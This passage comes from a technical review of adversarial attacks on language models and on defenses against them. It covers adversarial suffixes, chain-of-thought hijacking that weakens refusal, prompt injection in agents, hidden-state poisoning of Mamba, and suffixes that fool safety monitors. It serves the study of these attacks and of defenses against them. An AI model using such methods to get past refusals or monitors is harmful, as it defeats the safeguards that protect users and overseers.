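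Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, repeated the test on the same five models with attacks on agents, which call tools and read their output over several steps. They also trained a classifier that learns a weight for every head's attention. The table gives the average AUROC when both methods learned from simple generated sentences like those of Hung and colleagues.

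| Test set | Selected heads | Classifier on all heads |
|---|---|---|
| Short single-message injections | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Injections in emails | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Injections in tool output (InjecAgent) | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Multi-step agent tasks (AgentDojo) | 0.57 | 0.62 |

On AgentDojo, a collection of realistic tasks in settings such as banking, the original detector did little better than guessing. When Kawasaki and Lee trained both methods on AgentDojo, the original detector reached 0.62 and the classifier 0.94. So attention still carries a trace of the injection in these tasks, but the trace differs from the one in short texts.

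In Qwen2-1.5B, 42% of the heads gave the user's task a larger share of attention when an injection was present. Hung and colleagues' method discards all such heads because it selects only heads whose attention moves away from the task. The AgentDojo figures come from only 51 examples, and about a quarter of the heads changed sign when Kawasaki and Lee redrew the sample, so the figures are weak evidence about any particular head. The evidence for the overall pattern is stronger. The learned weights for AgentDojo had almost nothing in common with those for the other collections.

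Neither study tested whether changing the attention would return the model to its original task. A detector can also work without showing why the model obeys an injection, because attention may shift in response to a strange instruction whether or not the model follows it.

### Reasoning models and larger models

Reasoning models write a chain of thought that puts thousands of tokens between the request and the answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) studied whether this weakens refusal in Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. They first confirmed that one direction in the residual stream controls refusal in this model too. Removing that direction raised the model's answer rate on harmful requests from 11% to 91%, and adding it lowered the answer rate on harmless requests from 94% to 1%.

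They then varied the length of harmless reasoning from 1,000 to 47,000 tokens and measured how strongly this direction was present at the last token of the input. As the reasoning grew longer, the signal weakened for harmful requests, most of all in the late layers, but hardly changed for harmless ones. A second open model, GPT-OSS-20B, showed a similar pattern. Because Zhao and colleagues controlled the length, this is experimental evidence that longer reasoning weakens the refusal signal in their setting.

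They call the effect refusal dilution and attribute it to attention. Attention dilution could produce a similar effect. If all tokens get equal weight, a 50-token request gets 5% of the total in a text of 1,000 tokens and about 0.1% in a text of 47,000. Long reasoning can therefore draw weight away from the request without any single token having a high score, whereas a 20-token suffix needs high scores to draw the same weight.

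For each head, Zhao and colleagues compared the attention weight on the harmful request with the weight on a harmless part of the same prompt, and they report that attention moved away from the request as the reasoning grew. Extra tokens alone cannot change the ratio of these weights, because they shrink the weights of all existing tokens by the same factor. The ratio can change only if the attention scores do, for instance because the last token's query is different after a long stretch of unrelated reasoning. They also switched off heads that this analysis had picked out and conclude that some play a causal role in refusal.

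Reasoning length does not reliably predict attack success outside this controlled setting. When Zhao and colleagues ran their full attack against GPT-5-mini on 50 harmful requests, it succeeded on 72% at minimal reasoning effort, 76% at low effort and 68% at high effort. The sample is too small to distinguish these rates. They also point out that the effort setting and the length of the reasoning are separate controls, so the comparison cannot show whether length matters in that model.

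There is hardly any evidence about attention in much larger models. Yin and colleagues examined Llama-3-70B, but so few attacks on it succeeded that they treat the results as supplementary. Zhao and colleagues tested their attack on four commercial models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, and it succeeded on more than 90% of 100 harmful requests for each model. Only the companies that run these models can see their attention weights, so outside researchers can see that such an attack works but cannot block a head or copy an attention output to find out why.

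## Whether limiting attention's sensitivity makes models more robust

If the sensitivity of attention makes transformers vulnerable, reducing that sensitivity should make them harder to attack. Researchers have tried this by changing how they train transformers or by changing the attention formula.

"Sensitivity" can mean two things here, and a method can reduce one without the other. The Lipschitz constant limits how much the output changes when existing vectors change slightly. A cap on attention weight limits how much of the output one token can control, which matters more when an attacker inserts a token. L2 attention has a finite Lipschitz constant. It also limits one inserted token to at most half the weight at any other position, because every query is closest to its own token's key, but twenty inserted tokens could together take 95%.

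### A penalty on the softmax Jacobian

Yudin and colleagues' regularizer, JaSMin, adds a term to the training loss of an image transformer. The term uses $g_1=p_{(1)}(1-p_{(1)}+p_{(2)})$, their bound on the softmax Jacobian for a row whose two largest weights are $p_{(1)}$ and $p_{(2)}$. For each head, JaSMin takes the maximum or mean of $\log g_1$ over all queries, then sums the results over all heads and layers. Training then favours attention weights that change little when the scores change.

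This penalty is small both when attention is spread across many tokens and when it is concentrated on one. If $g_1$ is at most 0.09, the largest weight must be either below 0.1 or above 0.9. Among 100 tokens, $g_1$ is exactly 0.01 when every token has 1% of the weight, and also when one token has 99% and the others share the rest equally. This version of JaSMin therefore makes the softmax less sensitive without capping any token's weight.

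A second version penalizes the logarithm of $g_1/g_k$, where $g_k$ is the same expression for the $k$-th and next largest weights. With $k=10$, the ratio is 1 when all 100 tokens have equal weight and 99 when one token holds 99%. This version does favour a cap, because by these formulas no token can hold more than 28% of the weight if the ratio is at most 2. But the penalty only shapes attention on the training images, so an unusual patch can still score very highly later.

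Yudin and colleagues tested both versions on a pretrained ViT-B, which they trained further on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. The attacks could change every pixel by up to 2/255 or 4/255 of the brightness range. PGD took four gradient steps, and AutoAttack combines several stronger methods. The table gives accuracy in percent for the setting of each penalty that did best against PGD at 2/255.

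| Images and training | No attack | PGD, 2/255 | PGD, 4/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 98.6 | 45.5 | 19.7 | 2.1 |
| CIFAR-10, penalty on $g_1$ | 96.7 | 45.0 | 24.2 | 4.4 |
| CIFAR-10, penalty on $g_1/g_{10}$ | 98.2 | 51.6 | 26.4 | 2.8 |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 90.9 | 26.9 | 12.9 | 2.1 |
| CIFAR-100, penalty on $g_1$ | 89.0 | 33.3 | 19.0 | 4.2 |
| CIFAR-100, penalty on $g_1/g_{10}$ | 89.1 | 33.5 | 19.6 | 3.7 |

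JaSMin also considerably lowered the network's Jacobian norm on CIFAR-100. For comparison, Yudin and colleagues trained models with Specformer, which penalizes the largest singular values of the query, key and value matrices. Specformer hardly changed the average Jacobian norm and raised accuracy against PGD at 2/255 on CIFAR-100 by at most 1.4 points. So the method that lowered local sensitivity more also gave more protection, as the sensitivity explanation predicts.

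The protection is small, however, as no model classified even 5% of the images correctly under AutoAttack. The larger gains against PGD may partly reflect a weaker attack, because a search of only four steps is less effective when the model's gradients are smaller. None of the attacks inserted a token or, like Lovisotto and colleagues' attack, painted a patch that draws attention, so the experiment provides little evidence about capture.

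### Averages that discount outliers

A head can also become less sensitive through the way it combines values, without any change to its attention weights. Hou, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *ProTransformer*, start from the fact that a head's ordinary output, $\sum_j a_jv_j$ with attention weights $a_j$ and values $v_j$, is the point $z$ that minimizes

$$\sum_j a_j\,\|v_j-z\|^2.$$

This is a weighted least-squares estimate, which outliers can move a long way because it squares their distances. Hou and colleagues replace the square with a penalty $\rho$ that grows more slowly, and approximate the new minimum by repeating

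$$z_{\text{new}}=\frac{\sum_j a_jw_jv_j}{\sum_j a_jw_j},\qquad w_j=\frac{\rho'(r_j)}{2r_j},\qquad r_j=\|v_j-z\|.$$

The procedure starts from the ordinary output and usually runs for three rounds, reweighting each value according to its distance $r_j$ from the current estimate. The Huber penalty keeps a value's full weight if $r_j$ is within $\delta$ and multiplies the weight by $\delta/r_j$ if it is larger. The minimax concave penalty (MCP) multiplies the weight by $1/r_j-1/\gamma$ and drops the value completely if $r_j$ exceeds $\gamma$. Both penalties can be added to a trained model without further training.

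The result depends on how much attention weight the outlier holds. Suppose the existing tokens all have value 0 and an inserted token has value 10. If the inserted token holds 30% of the weight, the ordinary weighted average is 3. Penalizing the plain distance instead of its square gives the weighted median, which is 0. But if the inserted token holds 60%, the average is 6 and the median is 10, because the median treats the original tokens as the outliers once the inserted token holds most of the weight.

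The same happens with "zx" in "the red car stopped", where the inserted token takes 0.80 of the weight. Three rounds with the Huber penalty and $\delta=1$ raise its effective share to 0.90, and the output moves 3.0 from its original position, compared with 2.6 under ordinary attention. A robust average thus limits the effect of an unusual value that has a minority of the weight, but it can slightly increase the effect of one that has most of the weight.

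Most of the language tests used attacks that alter existing words, such as TextFooler, which replaces important words with synonyms until a classifier's answer changes. The table shows percent accuracy on AG News, a collection of news articles sorted into four topics, before and after Hou and colleagues added the MCP version.

| Model | No attack | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 94.2 → 93.2 | 19.7 → 39.2 |
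| RoBERTa | 93.4 → 93.7 | 13.0 → 24.4 |
| DistilBERT | 93.5 → 93.9 | 13.2 → 29.3 |
| ALBERT | 93.0 → 93.8 | 20.6 → 48.9 |

These are large gains for a change that needs no training. Training BERT on TextFooler's examples raised its accuracy under attack to 42.1%, and combining that training with the robust average raised it to 56.8%. Hou and colleagues also found that an attacker's substitute words tend to have values further from BERT's original output than those of the words they replace, which supports the idea that outlying values cause some of the errors. The main drawback is speed, as three rounds raised BERT's average running time from 6.1 to 14.3 milliseconds.

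MCP worked well in T5, a language model with 770 million parameters. When an attacker changed 12 words of the instructions for a sentiment task, accuracy was 61.4% with MCP and 29.7% without it. The larger LLaMA-7B needed a gentler penalty because MCP lowered its accuracy too much even without an attack. Hou and colleagues attribute this loss to MCP's effect on small distances, where Huber still behaves like the ordinary average.

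Their image results look stronger than they are because the main CIFAR-10 comparison combines figures from two different settings. It lists 98.4% accuracy without an attack and 33.4% against PGD at 8/255, compared with 98.7% and 0.3% for an ordinary ViT. But the setting that reached 98.4% got only 3.0% under that attack, and the one that reached 33.4% got 91.4% without an attack. MCP may also make PGD less effective without removing the weakness, since a value that drops out completely contributes no gradient.

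### Suffixes aimed at the defended model

Hou and colleagues tested inserted tokens by running GCG suffixes against the chat model Vicuna-7B, defended with the Huber penalty. In the first test, the suffixes came from a search against ordinary Vicuna. In the second, the search used the defended model's own gradients. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, with the second test measured at the end of the longest search.

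| Model | Suffixes made for ordinary Vicuna | Suffixes made for the model under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Vicuna | 91.8 | 87.4 |
| Huber, $\delta=0.5$ | 36.4 | 82.4 |
| Huber, $\delta=0.3$ | 21.8 | 78.6 |
| Huber, $\delta=0.1$ | 1.8 | not reported |

Most of the protection disappears when the attacker searches against the defended model. Hou and colleagues report an average improvement of 10.4 points in this test, but they calculate it using whichever $\delta$ did best at each stage of the search. A defender has to choose one $\delta$ in advance, which gives an average improvement of between 6.0 and 9.7 points.

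The first test cannot show that the robust average fixed a weakness in attention, because many changes stop a suffix made for another model. SmoothLLM, for example, leaves attention unchanged and instead randomly alters characters in several copies of the prompt, then combines the answers. With the strongest of its random character swaps, it reduced the success of the same suffixes on ordinary Vicuna from 91.8% to 0.9%. GCG tunes a suffix to one model's exact calculations, so disturbing either the text or the calculations can break it. The same doubt applies to the result of suppressing the strongest attention contributions in Gemma2-2B.

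The second attack may succeed partly because a suffix has about twenty tokens. If the search finds tokens whose values point in similar directions and that together hold most of the weight, the robust average treats them as the majority and follows them. Hou and colleagues did not measure attention weights or values during the attack, so this is only a possibility.

Hou and colleagues also did not report how well the altered Vicuna answered ordinary requests, so it is unclear how much the strongest setting, $\delta=0.1$, degrades those answers. At that setting, almost every value counts as an outlier, so the heads compute something quite different from what they learned in training. They counted an attack as stopped when the answer contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", so a model that refused every request would score perfectly.

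### Limits on every weight matrix

Newhouse and colleagues limited every weight matrix in the transformer, not only those in its attention layers, by shrinking each matrix's largest singular values during training. An exact cap would require an expensive decomposition of every matrix at every step, so they apply two polynomials in turn:

$$x\mapsto x-\alpha x^3,\qquad\text{then}\qquad x\mapsto x+\alpha x^3.$$

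Applying the two polynomials to a matrix changes only its singular values. With $\alpha=0.1$, a singular value of 1 shrinks to 0.973, while one of 0.1 shrinks by less than a thousandth of a percent, because the second polynomial almost undoes the first for small values. The method combines the polynomials with Muon, an optimizer whose updates have a known maximum size. With the right $\alpha$, this provably keeps every singular value below the chosen limit.

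A transformer with two million parameters and a Lipschitz bound below 2 reached 60% accuracy on Shakespeare's text. The largest model lost nearly half its accuracy at a bound below 10, but this does not show how much of the loss came from limiting attention, because the same limits also applied to the feed-forward layers.

Newhouse and colleagues tested adversarial robustness on a simple CIFAR-10 classifier without attention. They compared a version with a Lipschitz bound of 15.2 to one trained in the usual way, whose bound was about 7,600. Both classified about 45% of unaltered images correctly. As the attacks on 2,000 test images grew larger, the constrained version kept more of its accuracy. The constrained version gave the correct class a lower probability at first, but that probability fell more slowly.

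This is evidence that smoother networks resist small perturbations better, although the two versions also differed in their optimizer. Neither version contains attention, so the result supports the general smoothness argument but does not show whether a transformer with a small Lipschitz bound resists attacks.

Limiting the weight matrices could also cap a token's attention weight, because small query and key matrices keep the scores in a narrow range as long as the token vectors stay bounded. Of the methods here, this comes closest to controlling both kinds of sensitivity. However, even a 10% cap among 1,000 tokens would require $\|A\|R^2$ to be about 40 times smaller than the lowest values in BERT and GPT-2.

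### Certificates that count inserted characters

The bounds above do not cover an added token. By contrast, LipsLev, which Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) introduced in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, certifies robustness to a limited number of edits. They built it for classifiers that read text one character at a time, so each edit changes a character rather than a token.

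Before LipsLev, the methods that could certify text classifiers with certainty could not handle arbitrary insertions. Many of them use interval bound propagation, which tracks the lowest and highest value each number in the network could take and requires an input of fixed length. It fails even for replacements if the attacker may change any character to any other, because the intervals at every position must then cover the whole alphabet and so include every text of that length. Researchers have therefore usually certified only replacements from a short list, such as synonyms, and such methods have verified transformers against the same kind of change.

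LipsLev uses the ERP distance to compare texts between layers, where each text is a sequence of vectors. This distance is the smallest total over all ways of aligning the two sequences, where each matched pair adds the distance between its vectors and each skipped vector adds its norm. If characters are one-hot vectors and the norm is the largest absolute entry, the ERP distance equals the edit distance.

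The classifier embeds each character, applies convolutional layers, sums the results over all positions, and multiplies by a final matrix. For the difference between the logits of the correct class $y$ and a rival $\hat y$, the constant per edit is

$$G=\|w_{\hat y}-w_y\|\;M(E)\prod_{i}M(K_i).$$

Here $w_y$ and $w_{\hat y}$ are the final weights for the two classes. $M(E)$ is the larger of the greatest length of any character's embedding and the greatest distance between two embeddings, since an edit adds or removes one embedding or replaces one with another. $M(K_i)$ is the sum of the norms of the matrices in convolutional layer $i$, one for each place in its window. If the correct class leads by $m$, fewer than $m/G$ edits cannot change the answer. For example, with $G=1$ and a lead of 2.5, no two edits can change it.

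These certificates hold against every attacker, including one who knows the model completely, but they cover very few edits. On AG News, the model classified 38.80% of test articles correctly with a guarantee against any one edit, and 13.93% with a guarantee against any two. Adding a suffix of twenty tokens with four characters each would take 80 edits. The method needs only one pass through the network, and Abad Rocamora and colleagues found it at least 10,000 times faster than earlier methods.

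Randomized smoothing can also certify robustness to inserted tokens. It classifies many randomly altered copies of a text and uses the votes to derive a guarantee. The guarantee holds only with a stated probability, and the method requires running the model many times, but it works for any classifier. Because it treats the model as a black box, it doesn't test whether attention makes the model vulnerable.

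LipsLev's approach would need a cap on attention weight to cover a transformer. In a convolutional layer, an inserted character falls into only a few windows, so it changes only a few outputs, however long the text is. In attention without a mask, an inserted token can change the output at all $n$ existing positions. If it takes nearly all of every query's attention weight, each output can move by up to $2R\|V\|$, and the ERP distance between the old and new outputs can grow in proportion to $n$.

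If the gap between the highest and lowest possible scores is at most $g$, the inserted token's weight at each position is at most $e^g/n$. The $n$ changes add up to at most $2R\|V\|e^g$ for a text of any length, and the new token's own output adds at most $R\|V\|$. The total for one head is about 16 times $R\|V\|$ with a gap of 2, and about 590 times $R\|V\|$ with a gap of 5.69, the average in Gemma 2B on a code file. A certificate for a deep network would multiply such factors across layers.

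## Attention-specific and generic explanations compared

Transformers may be vulnerable to adversarial inputs for the same reasons as convolutional classifiers, with attention affecting only the details. Several well-known arguments of this kind apply to any large network, but they come from work on images, and some of their assumptions don't hold for text.

### Arguments that apply to any network

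Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued in 2015 that adversarial examples exist because networks are nearly linear. Suppose a linear function has $d$ weights with average absolute value $m$. An attacker who shifts every input entry by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign moves the output by $\epsilon md$, which can be large when $d$ is large, even if $\epsilon$ is tiny. With $\epsilon=2/255$ and $m=0.01$, the output moves by 0.24 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 entries, and by 11.8 for a standard ImageNet image, which has 150,528.

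An attacker who types text has to replace whole tokens, and a linear approximation may be poor over the distance between two embeddings. *GCG* relies on such an approximation when it uses gradients to choose candidate tokens. *PAL* (2024) tested how much the gradients help, using an improved version of GCG on Llama-2-7B. After 1,000 steps, the attack succeeded on 94% of harmful requests with gradients and on 78% with candidates chosen without them, so most of its success did not depend on gradients. The original GCG, which uses gradients, reached 56%.

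The second argument is concentration of measure. In high dimensions, nearly all points on a sphere lie close to any region that covers a reasonable share of the sphere. On a unit sphere in 768 dimensions, if a classifier errs on 1% of the surface, the average point is within about 0.08 of an error, although two random points are typically 1.41 apart. The argument assumes that inputs spread evenly over the sphere and that the attacker can move in any direction. Neither assumption holds for embedded text, because it occupies isolated points.

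Concentration also has a version for discrete text. Take strings of $n$ independent random tokens and suppose that a share $\delta$ of them has some property. By McDiarmid's inequality, a standard result on independent variables, the average string is at most

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{n}{2}\ln\tfrac1\delta}$$

replacements away from one with the property. Ordinary prose violates the independence assumption, but a meaningless suffix need not. If one in a million random 20-token suffixes worked against a model, the average random suffix would be at most 12 replacements from a working one, whatever the model's architecture.

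The bound is only useful if at least about 4 in $10^{18}$ suffixes work. Below that, the formula allows more than 20 replacements, and changing all 20 tokens can reach any suffix. There are about $10^{94}$ suffixes of this length, so $10^{76}$ of them could work and the bound would still be uninformative. Concentration explains why a search can find a working suffix if many exist, but not why they exist.

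Bubeck and Sellke proved in 2021 that a model with $p$ parameters that closely fits $n$ noisy examples with $d$ entries each must have a Lipschitz constant of at least roughly $\sqrt{nd/p}$. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, $nd$ is about 154 million, so a model with 1.5 million parameters that closely fits them would have a Lipschitz constant of at least about 10, ignoring the theorem's constant factors. A smooth fit needs about $nd$ parameters, while fitting the data at all needs only about $n$.

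The theorem assumes that the model fits the examples more closely than the noise in their labels would allow, and that the parameters have a limited size. It also assumes that the inputs concentrate, so that a smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all of them. Token embeddings violate this last condition, because if two common tokens have embeddings far apart, a very smooth function can be 0 at one and 1 at the other. Language models also don't usually memorize most of their training text. Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees only that the function is steep somewhere, which may not be near any text that an attacker can write.

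### Counting what an attacker controls

Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, derived a testable prediction from the argument about dimension. Fort hypothesized that an attacker needs a fixed number of input bits for each output bit they want to determine. With a vocabulary of about 50,000, choosing a token provides 15.6 bits of input. In Pythia-70m, a language model with 70 million parameters, each token's vector has 512 entries of 16 bits, or 8,192 bits. An attacker who controls the vector should therefore be about 500 times as powerful as one who can only choose the token.

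Fort measured how much of a model's output an attacker can control by changing embeddings and by replacing tokens. In the first experiment, the attacker could add any vector to the embeddings at the start of a text, and used gradients to make the model continue with a random string of tokens. With full control of one vector, the longest string the attacker could force half the time was about 24 tokens. In the second, the attacker could only replace tokens, and tried the whole vocabulary at each position in turn. Forcing one chosen output token took about 12 replacements, forcing two took 17, and forcing four took 33. On average, the attacker needed about 8 input tokens for each output token.

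One replaced token was therefore worth 0.005 of a controlled vector, against a predicted 0.002. That is close for such a simple theory. However, replacing tokens one position at a time is a weak search, and a better one would strengthen token attacks and move the measurement further from the prediction.

The theory also predicts that the number of output tokens per vector grows in proportion to the vector's length. The table gives some of Fort's results.

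| Model | Entries per vector | Output tokens per vector | Input bits per output bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 512 | 24 | 22 |
| Pythia-410m | 1,024 | 70 | 15 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 2,048 | 128 | 16 |
| Pythia-2.8b | 2,560 | 105 | 25 |
| Phi-1.5 | 2,048 | 78 | 27 |
| Phi-1 | 2,048 | 43 | 49 |

The Pythia models roughly follow the prediction, although the largest is harder to control than the next largest. Phi-1, a Microsoft model trained on different data, has vectors of the same dimension as those of Pythia-1.4b, but an attack on it needs three times as many input bits per output bit. Dimension alone therefore does not determine how many input bits an attack needs.

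Fort also put no limit on the size of the added vectors, so the experiment measures how much an attacker can control, not how smooth the model is. All the models were small, the targets were random tokens, and the attacks had no refusals to overcome. No published work seems to have repeated the count on chat models or with a stronger token search.

Fort measured how an attacker's control over Pythia-70m's output changes when unrelated text separates the attacked vector from the output. Up to about 100 tokens of text made no difference. Beyond that, control fell slowly, to about 8 output tokens after 2,000 tokens of text. Counting the bits the attacker controls would not predict this fall, because that number is the same at every distance. Attention dilution with equal weights would predict a twentyfold fall between 100 and 2,000 tokens, but control fell only threefold. Dilution may have had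 so little effect because an attacker who can choose the whole vector can also raise its attention scores.

### Smoothness in attention and convolution

If smoothness explained robustness across architectures, the smoother architecture should be harder to fool. *Is Smoothness the Key to Robustness?* (Chen, 2024) compared transformers with ResNets, a family of convolutional networks, and concluded that attention is both smoother and more robust.

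The theoretical part compares upper bounds for layers with random weights of standard deviation $\sigma$. For typical sizes and $\sigma=0.05$, the bounds are about 0.74 for attention and about 15 for convolution, leaving out constant factors. But the attention theorem assumes that the norm of $A$, the matrix that combines queries and keys, is at least $2/\sigma^2$, or 800 here. Random matrices of the size in Chen's example give a norm of about 0.6, so the theorem does not cover the example. The attention bound also lacks the exponential factor that Castin and colleagues showed to be unavoidable for a closely related distance.

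The experiments used a different measure. Chen summarized the geometric arrangement of the test images' vectors at each layer, measured how much this arrangement changed between neighbouring layers, and recorded the largest relative jump in that change. A low value means the network transforms its data gradually from layer to layer. The measure does not capture how much the output changes when the input changes.

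Chen trained the models on CIFAR-10 and tested them on images with five kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur. The last column of the table gives the average drop in accuracy over the five kinds.

| Model | Largest jump (lower is smoother) | Accuracy, clean images | Average loss, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, small | 0.97 | 77.8 | 24.9 |
| ViT, base | 1.15 | 85.2 | 19.8 |
| ViT, large | 0.82 | 87.0 | 47.1 |
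| ResNet-18 | 2.29 | 90.9 | 35.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.45 | 91.4 | 37.0 |
| ResNet-101 | 1.50 | 91.8 | 33.8 |

The three transformers were smoother than the ResNets by this measure, and two of them lost less accuracy. The large ViT was the smoothest model and lost the most accuracy on four of the five corruptions. Among the transformers, smoother models lost more accuracy.

Random corruption is much weaker than an attack. Lovisotto and colleagues' optimized corner patch hurt every transformer more than it hurt ResNet-50. So a transformer can resist noise better than a convolutional network and still be easier to attack, and a single measure of smoothness cannot explain both results.

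### Attacks on models without attention

The most direct way to learn whether attention causes the vulnerability is to run the same attack on language models that do not use it. Mamba is the best-known such design. It reads a text one token at a time and keeps a hidden state of fixed size, which it updates by

$$h_t=\bar A_t h_{t-1}+\bar B_t x_t,$$

where $x_t$ is the current token's vector and both matrices depend on it. Mamba has no softmax and cannot look back at earlier tokens. Everything it retains about them is in $h_t$.

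Inserted tokens can also damage Mamba's state. Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026), in *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, point out that some tokens make $\bar A_t$ shrink the old state. If each of six such tokens multiplies it by at most 0.3, less than 0.1% of it remains, while the last token's contribution enters at full strength. A search for six-token triggers found one that left the first layer's state almost the same whether or not text came before it (cosine 0.997). As in attention capture, new tokens displace old ones from a limited capacity, but a transformer's later layers and positions can still attend to the displaced text, whereas Mamba has lost it.

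Overwriting the first layer was not enough to cause errors, though. A longer search produced triggers designed to overwrite it, but most of them harmed the model less than ordinary English phrases did. Similarly, capturing an attention head does not necessarily change the model's answer.

Le Mercier and colleagues measured the harm by giving models the abstract of a scientific paper, a short phrase such as a false statement that the task was complete, six more abstracts, and then true-or-false questions about the first abstract. A score of 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect answers.

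| Model | Design | No trigger | Average over seven triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2.8b | No attention | 0.242 | 0.091 |
| Pythia-2.8b | Transformer | 0.033 | 0.053 |
| SmolLM3-3B | Transformer | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| Jamba-1.7-Mini | One eighth attention, the rest Mamba | 1.000 | 0.998 |

Mamba lost most of an already low score. Pythia has the same size and training data, but it scored close to chance from the start, so its score had little room to fall. SmolLM3 started with a high score and kept almost all of it, but it is much more capable than Mamba and has had instruction training, which Mamba has not. Le Mercier and colleagues know of no instruction-trained Mamba of similar size to compare with SmolLM3, and they base their claim about architecture on the mechanism instead. Jamba's result suggests that a little attention is enough to recover what the Mamba layers lose, at least in this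 task.

They also tested prompt injection on Jamba and two Llama chat models. The table gives the attack success score, from 0 to 1, for the injected instruction alone, after a false statement that the original task was finished, and after a combination of several such tricks.

| Model | Injection alone | After a false completion | After combined tricks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamba-1.7-Mini | 0.490 | 0.713 | 0.743 |
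| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.403 | 0.380 | 0.510 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.272 | 0.398 | 0.165 |

Le Mercier and colleagues take the last column as evidence of a weakness specific to Mamba layers, since the combined tricks raised Jamba's score by half and lowered the larger Llama's. But the false completion, which accounted for most of the effect on Mamba, raised the larger Llama's score by 46% and Jamba's by 45%. The combined score fell in the larger Llama because another trick, an instruction to ignore what came before, made that model less likely to obey the injection. The difference between the two models' combined scores therefore looks more like a result of training than of architecture.

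Llewellyn, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable and Practical LLM Security Evaluations via Bayesian Modelling*, tried to remove such differences by comparing transformers and Mamba variants with the same training data or similar mathematical ability. They found notably higher vulnerability to some injection attacks in transformers and Mamba variants, but the findings were less definite when they allowed for random variation in the models' answers.

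There is even less work on jailbreaks in these models. Kadali and Papalexakis (2025), in *Do Internal Layers of LLMs Reveal Patterns for Jailbreak Detection?*, trained simple classifiers to recognize jailbreak prompts from the internal vectors of Mamba-2, a later version of Mamba. The best one reached an F1 score, which accounts for both missed jailbreaks and false alarms, of 94%, about the same as for a transformer. Jailbreak prompts can therefore be recognized from a model's internal vectors even when it has no attention. However, the classifiers may have detected only the prompts' style or topic, and the study did not measure whether any of the prompts worked.

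The decisive experiment would run an adversarial suffix search against a safety-trained model without attention and a matched transformer, but none seems to have been published. None of the existing comparisons includes RWKV, another design without softmax attention. The existing results show that inserted text can disrupt a model without attention weights, so softmax competition is not necessary for that kind of attack, but they do not show whether it is necessary for jailbreaks.

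### What each explanation predicts

Both accounts predict that attacks exist, so finding another successful attack does little to decide between them. They differ more on the details.

Fort's theory predicts that the number of output tokens an attacker can force grows in proportion to the number of input tokens, while attention capture predicts diminishing returns from a longer suffix. If every suffix token has a scaled score of 4 among 1,000 tokens that score zero, 20 suffix tokens receive 52% of the attention weight and 40 receive 69%. Experiments on chat models, including those of Fu and colleagues, do not distinguish well between the two explanations, because a longer suffix is also harder to optimize.

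Neither explanation fully accounts for the effect of position. The generic arguments do not include position, so they cannot explain why success on some models depends on whether the adversarial tokens come before or after the request. The attention explanation predicts that position matters, but its simple form fails for tokens before the request. Eddoubi and colleagues found that earlier layers gave those tokens more weight than later layers did, which is consistent with the tokens influencing the request's vectors early on and those vectors carrying the influence forward.

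The two kinds of explanation differ most clearly on universal suffixes. Suppose a chat model agrees to any given harmful request with probability one in a million. Forcing it to agree to one request takes about 20 bits. A 20-token suffix contains about 312 bits, so if every request were a separate problem, one suffix could be expected to work on at most about 15 requests, and on only one or two at Fort's measured exchange rate. The strongest suffixes that Ben-Tov and colleagues tested worked on 20% to 60% of 741 requests.

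Fort's own experiments also support this view. When one added vector had to steer several texts towards different targets at once, the number of tokens it could force in each was inversely proportional to the number of texts. Universal suffixes show no such decline, so the model must decide many requests by a shared mechanism, which one suffix can disrupt for all of them.

Attention capture at the template tokens could be that mechanism, since every request passes through the same few positions before the answer. It could also be the refusal direction, since refusals of many different requests depend on it. *LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* connects the two by finding that tokens in adversarial suffixes tend to become attention sinks, which reduce the residual stream's alignment with the refusal direction a little in each layer. Strengthening the influence of these sinks raised attack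 success by up to 276%, and weakening it lowered success by up to 84%.

*From Stories to Features* (2026) found a similar convergence in the effects of suffixes. It compared the vectors at the last template token before and after adding a suffix. Across models, meaningless suffixes shifted these vectors towards features opposed to safety, such as generating harmful content and disclosing secrets.

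Neither the attention-specific nor the generic explanation fits readable, persuasive prompts well. A prompt that sets a harmful request inside a story is not a small perturbation, and its author did not find it by searching a high-dimensional space. Hu and colleagues found that some of these attacks lower the attention that the request receives, but the hand-written jailbreaks in Ben-Tov and colleagues' comparison did not dominate the template tokens as optimized suffixes did. A model may simply have learned to answer requests that look like fiction or expert advice, which neither a Lipschitz constant nor an attention weight describes.

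### Whether attention is only the route

A serious objection to the attention-specific account is that it applies equally to any inserted text. Only attention carries information between positions, so blocking it would remove the effect of a harmless sentence just as it removes the effect of an adversarial suffix. On this view, attention transmits the suffix's effect, but the cause is what the model learned, especially in safety training.

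Experiments on small models directly support the routing picture. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Adversarial Suffixes Reveals Non-Robust Shortcuts of Safety Monitors* copied internal values from one run into another to trace how GCG suffixes fool four classifiers from the BERT family. The adversarial signal first formed in the feed-forward layers at the suffix's own positions, early in the network. Attention then carried it to other positions through the suffix tokens' keys. Separate searches converged on the same few feed-forward neurons, and the researchers used the meaning of those neurons to write readable attacks, which also fooled safety monitors about ten times as large. Chat models may work differently, since these classifiers label text rather than generate it.

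Training also matters a lot when the architecture stays the same. Llama 2 Chat and Vicuna both belong to the Llama family, but Meta gave Llama 2 Chat extensive safety training, while Vicuna's developers mainly trained it on shared conversations. The table gives success rates in percent from one comparison in *HarmBench* (2024), a standard test of attacks on chat models.

| Attack | Llama 2 7B Chat | Vicuna 7B |
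|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 3.0 | 52.0 |
| Hand-written jailbreaks | 2.8 | 60.4 |
| PAIR (a second model rewrites the request) | 19.0 | 82.0 |
| AutoDAN (automated search for readable prompts) | 1.0 | 84.0 |
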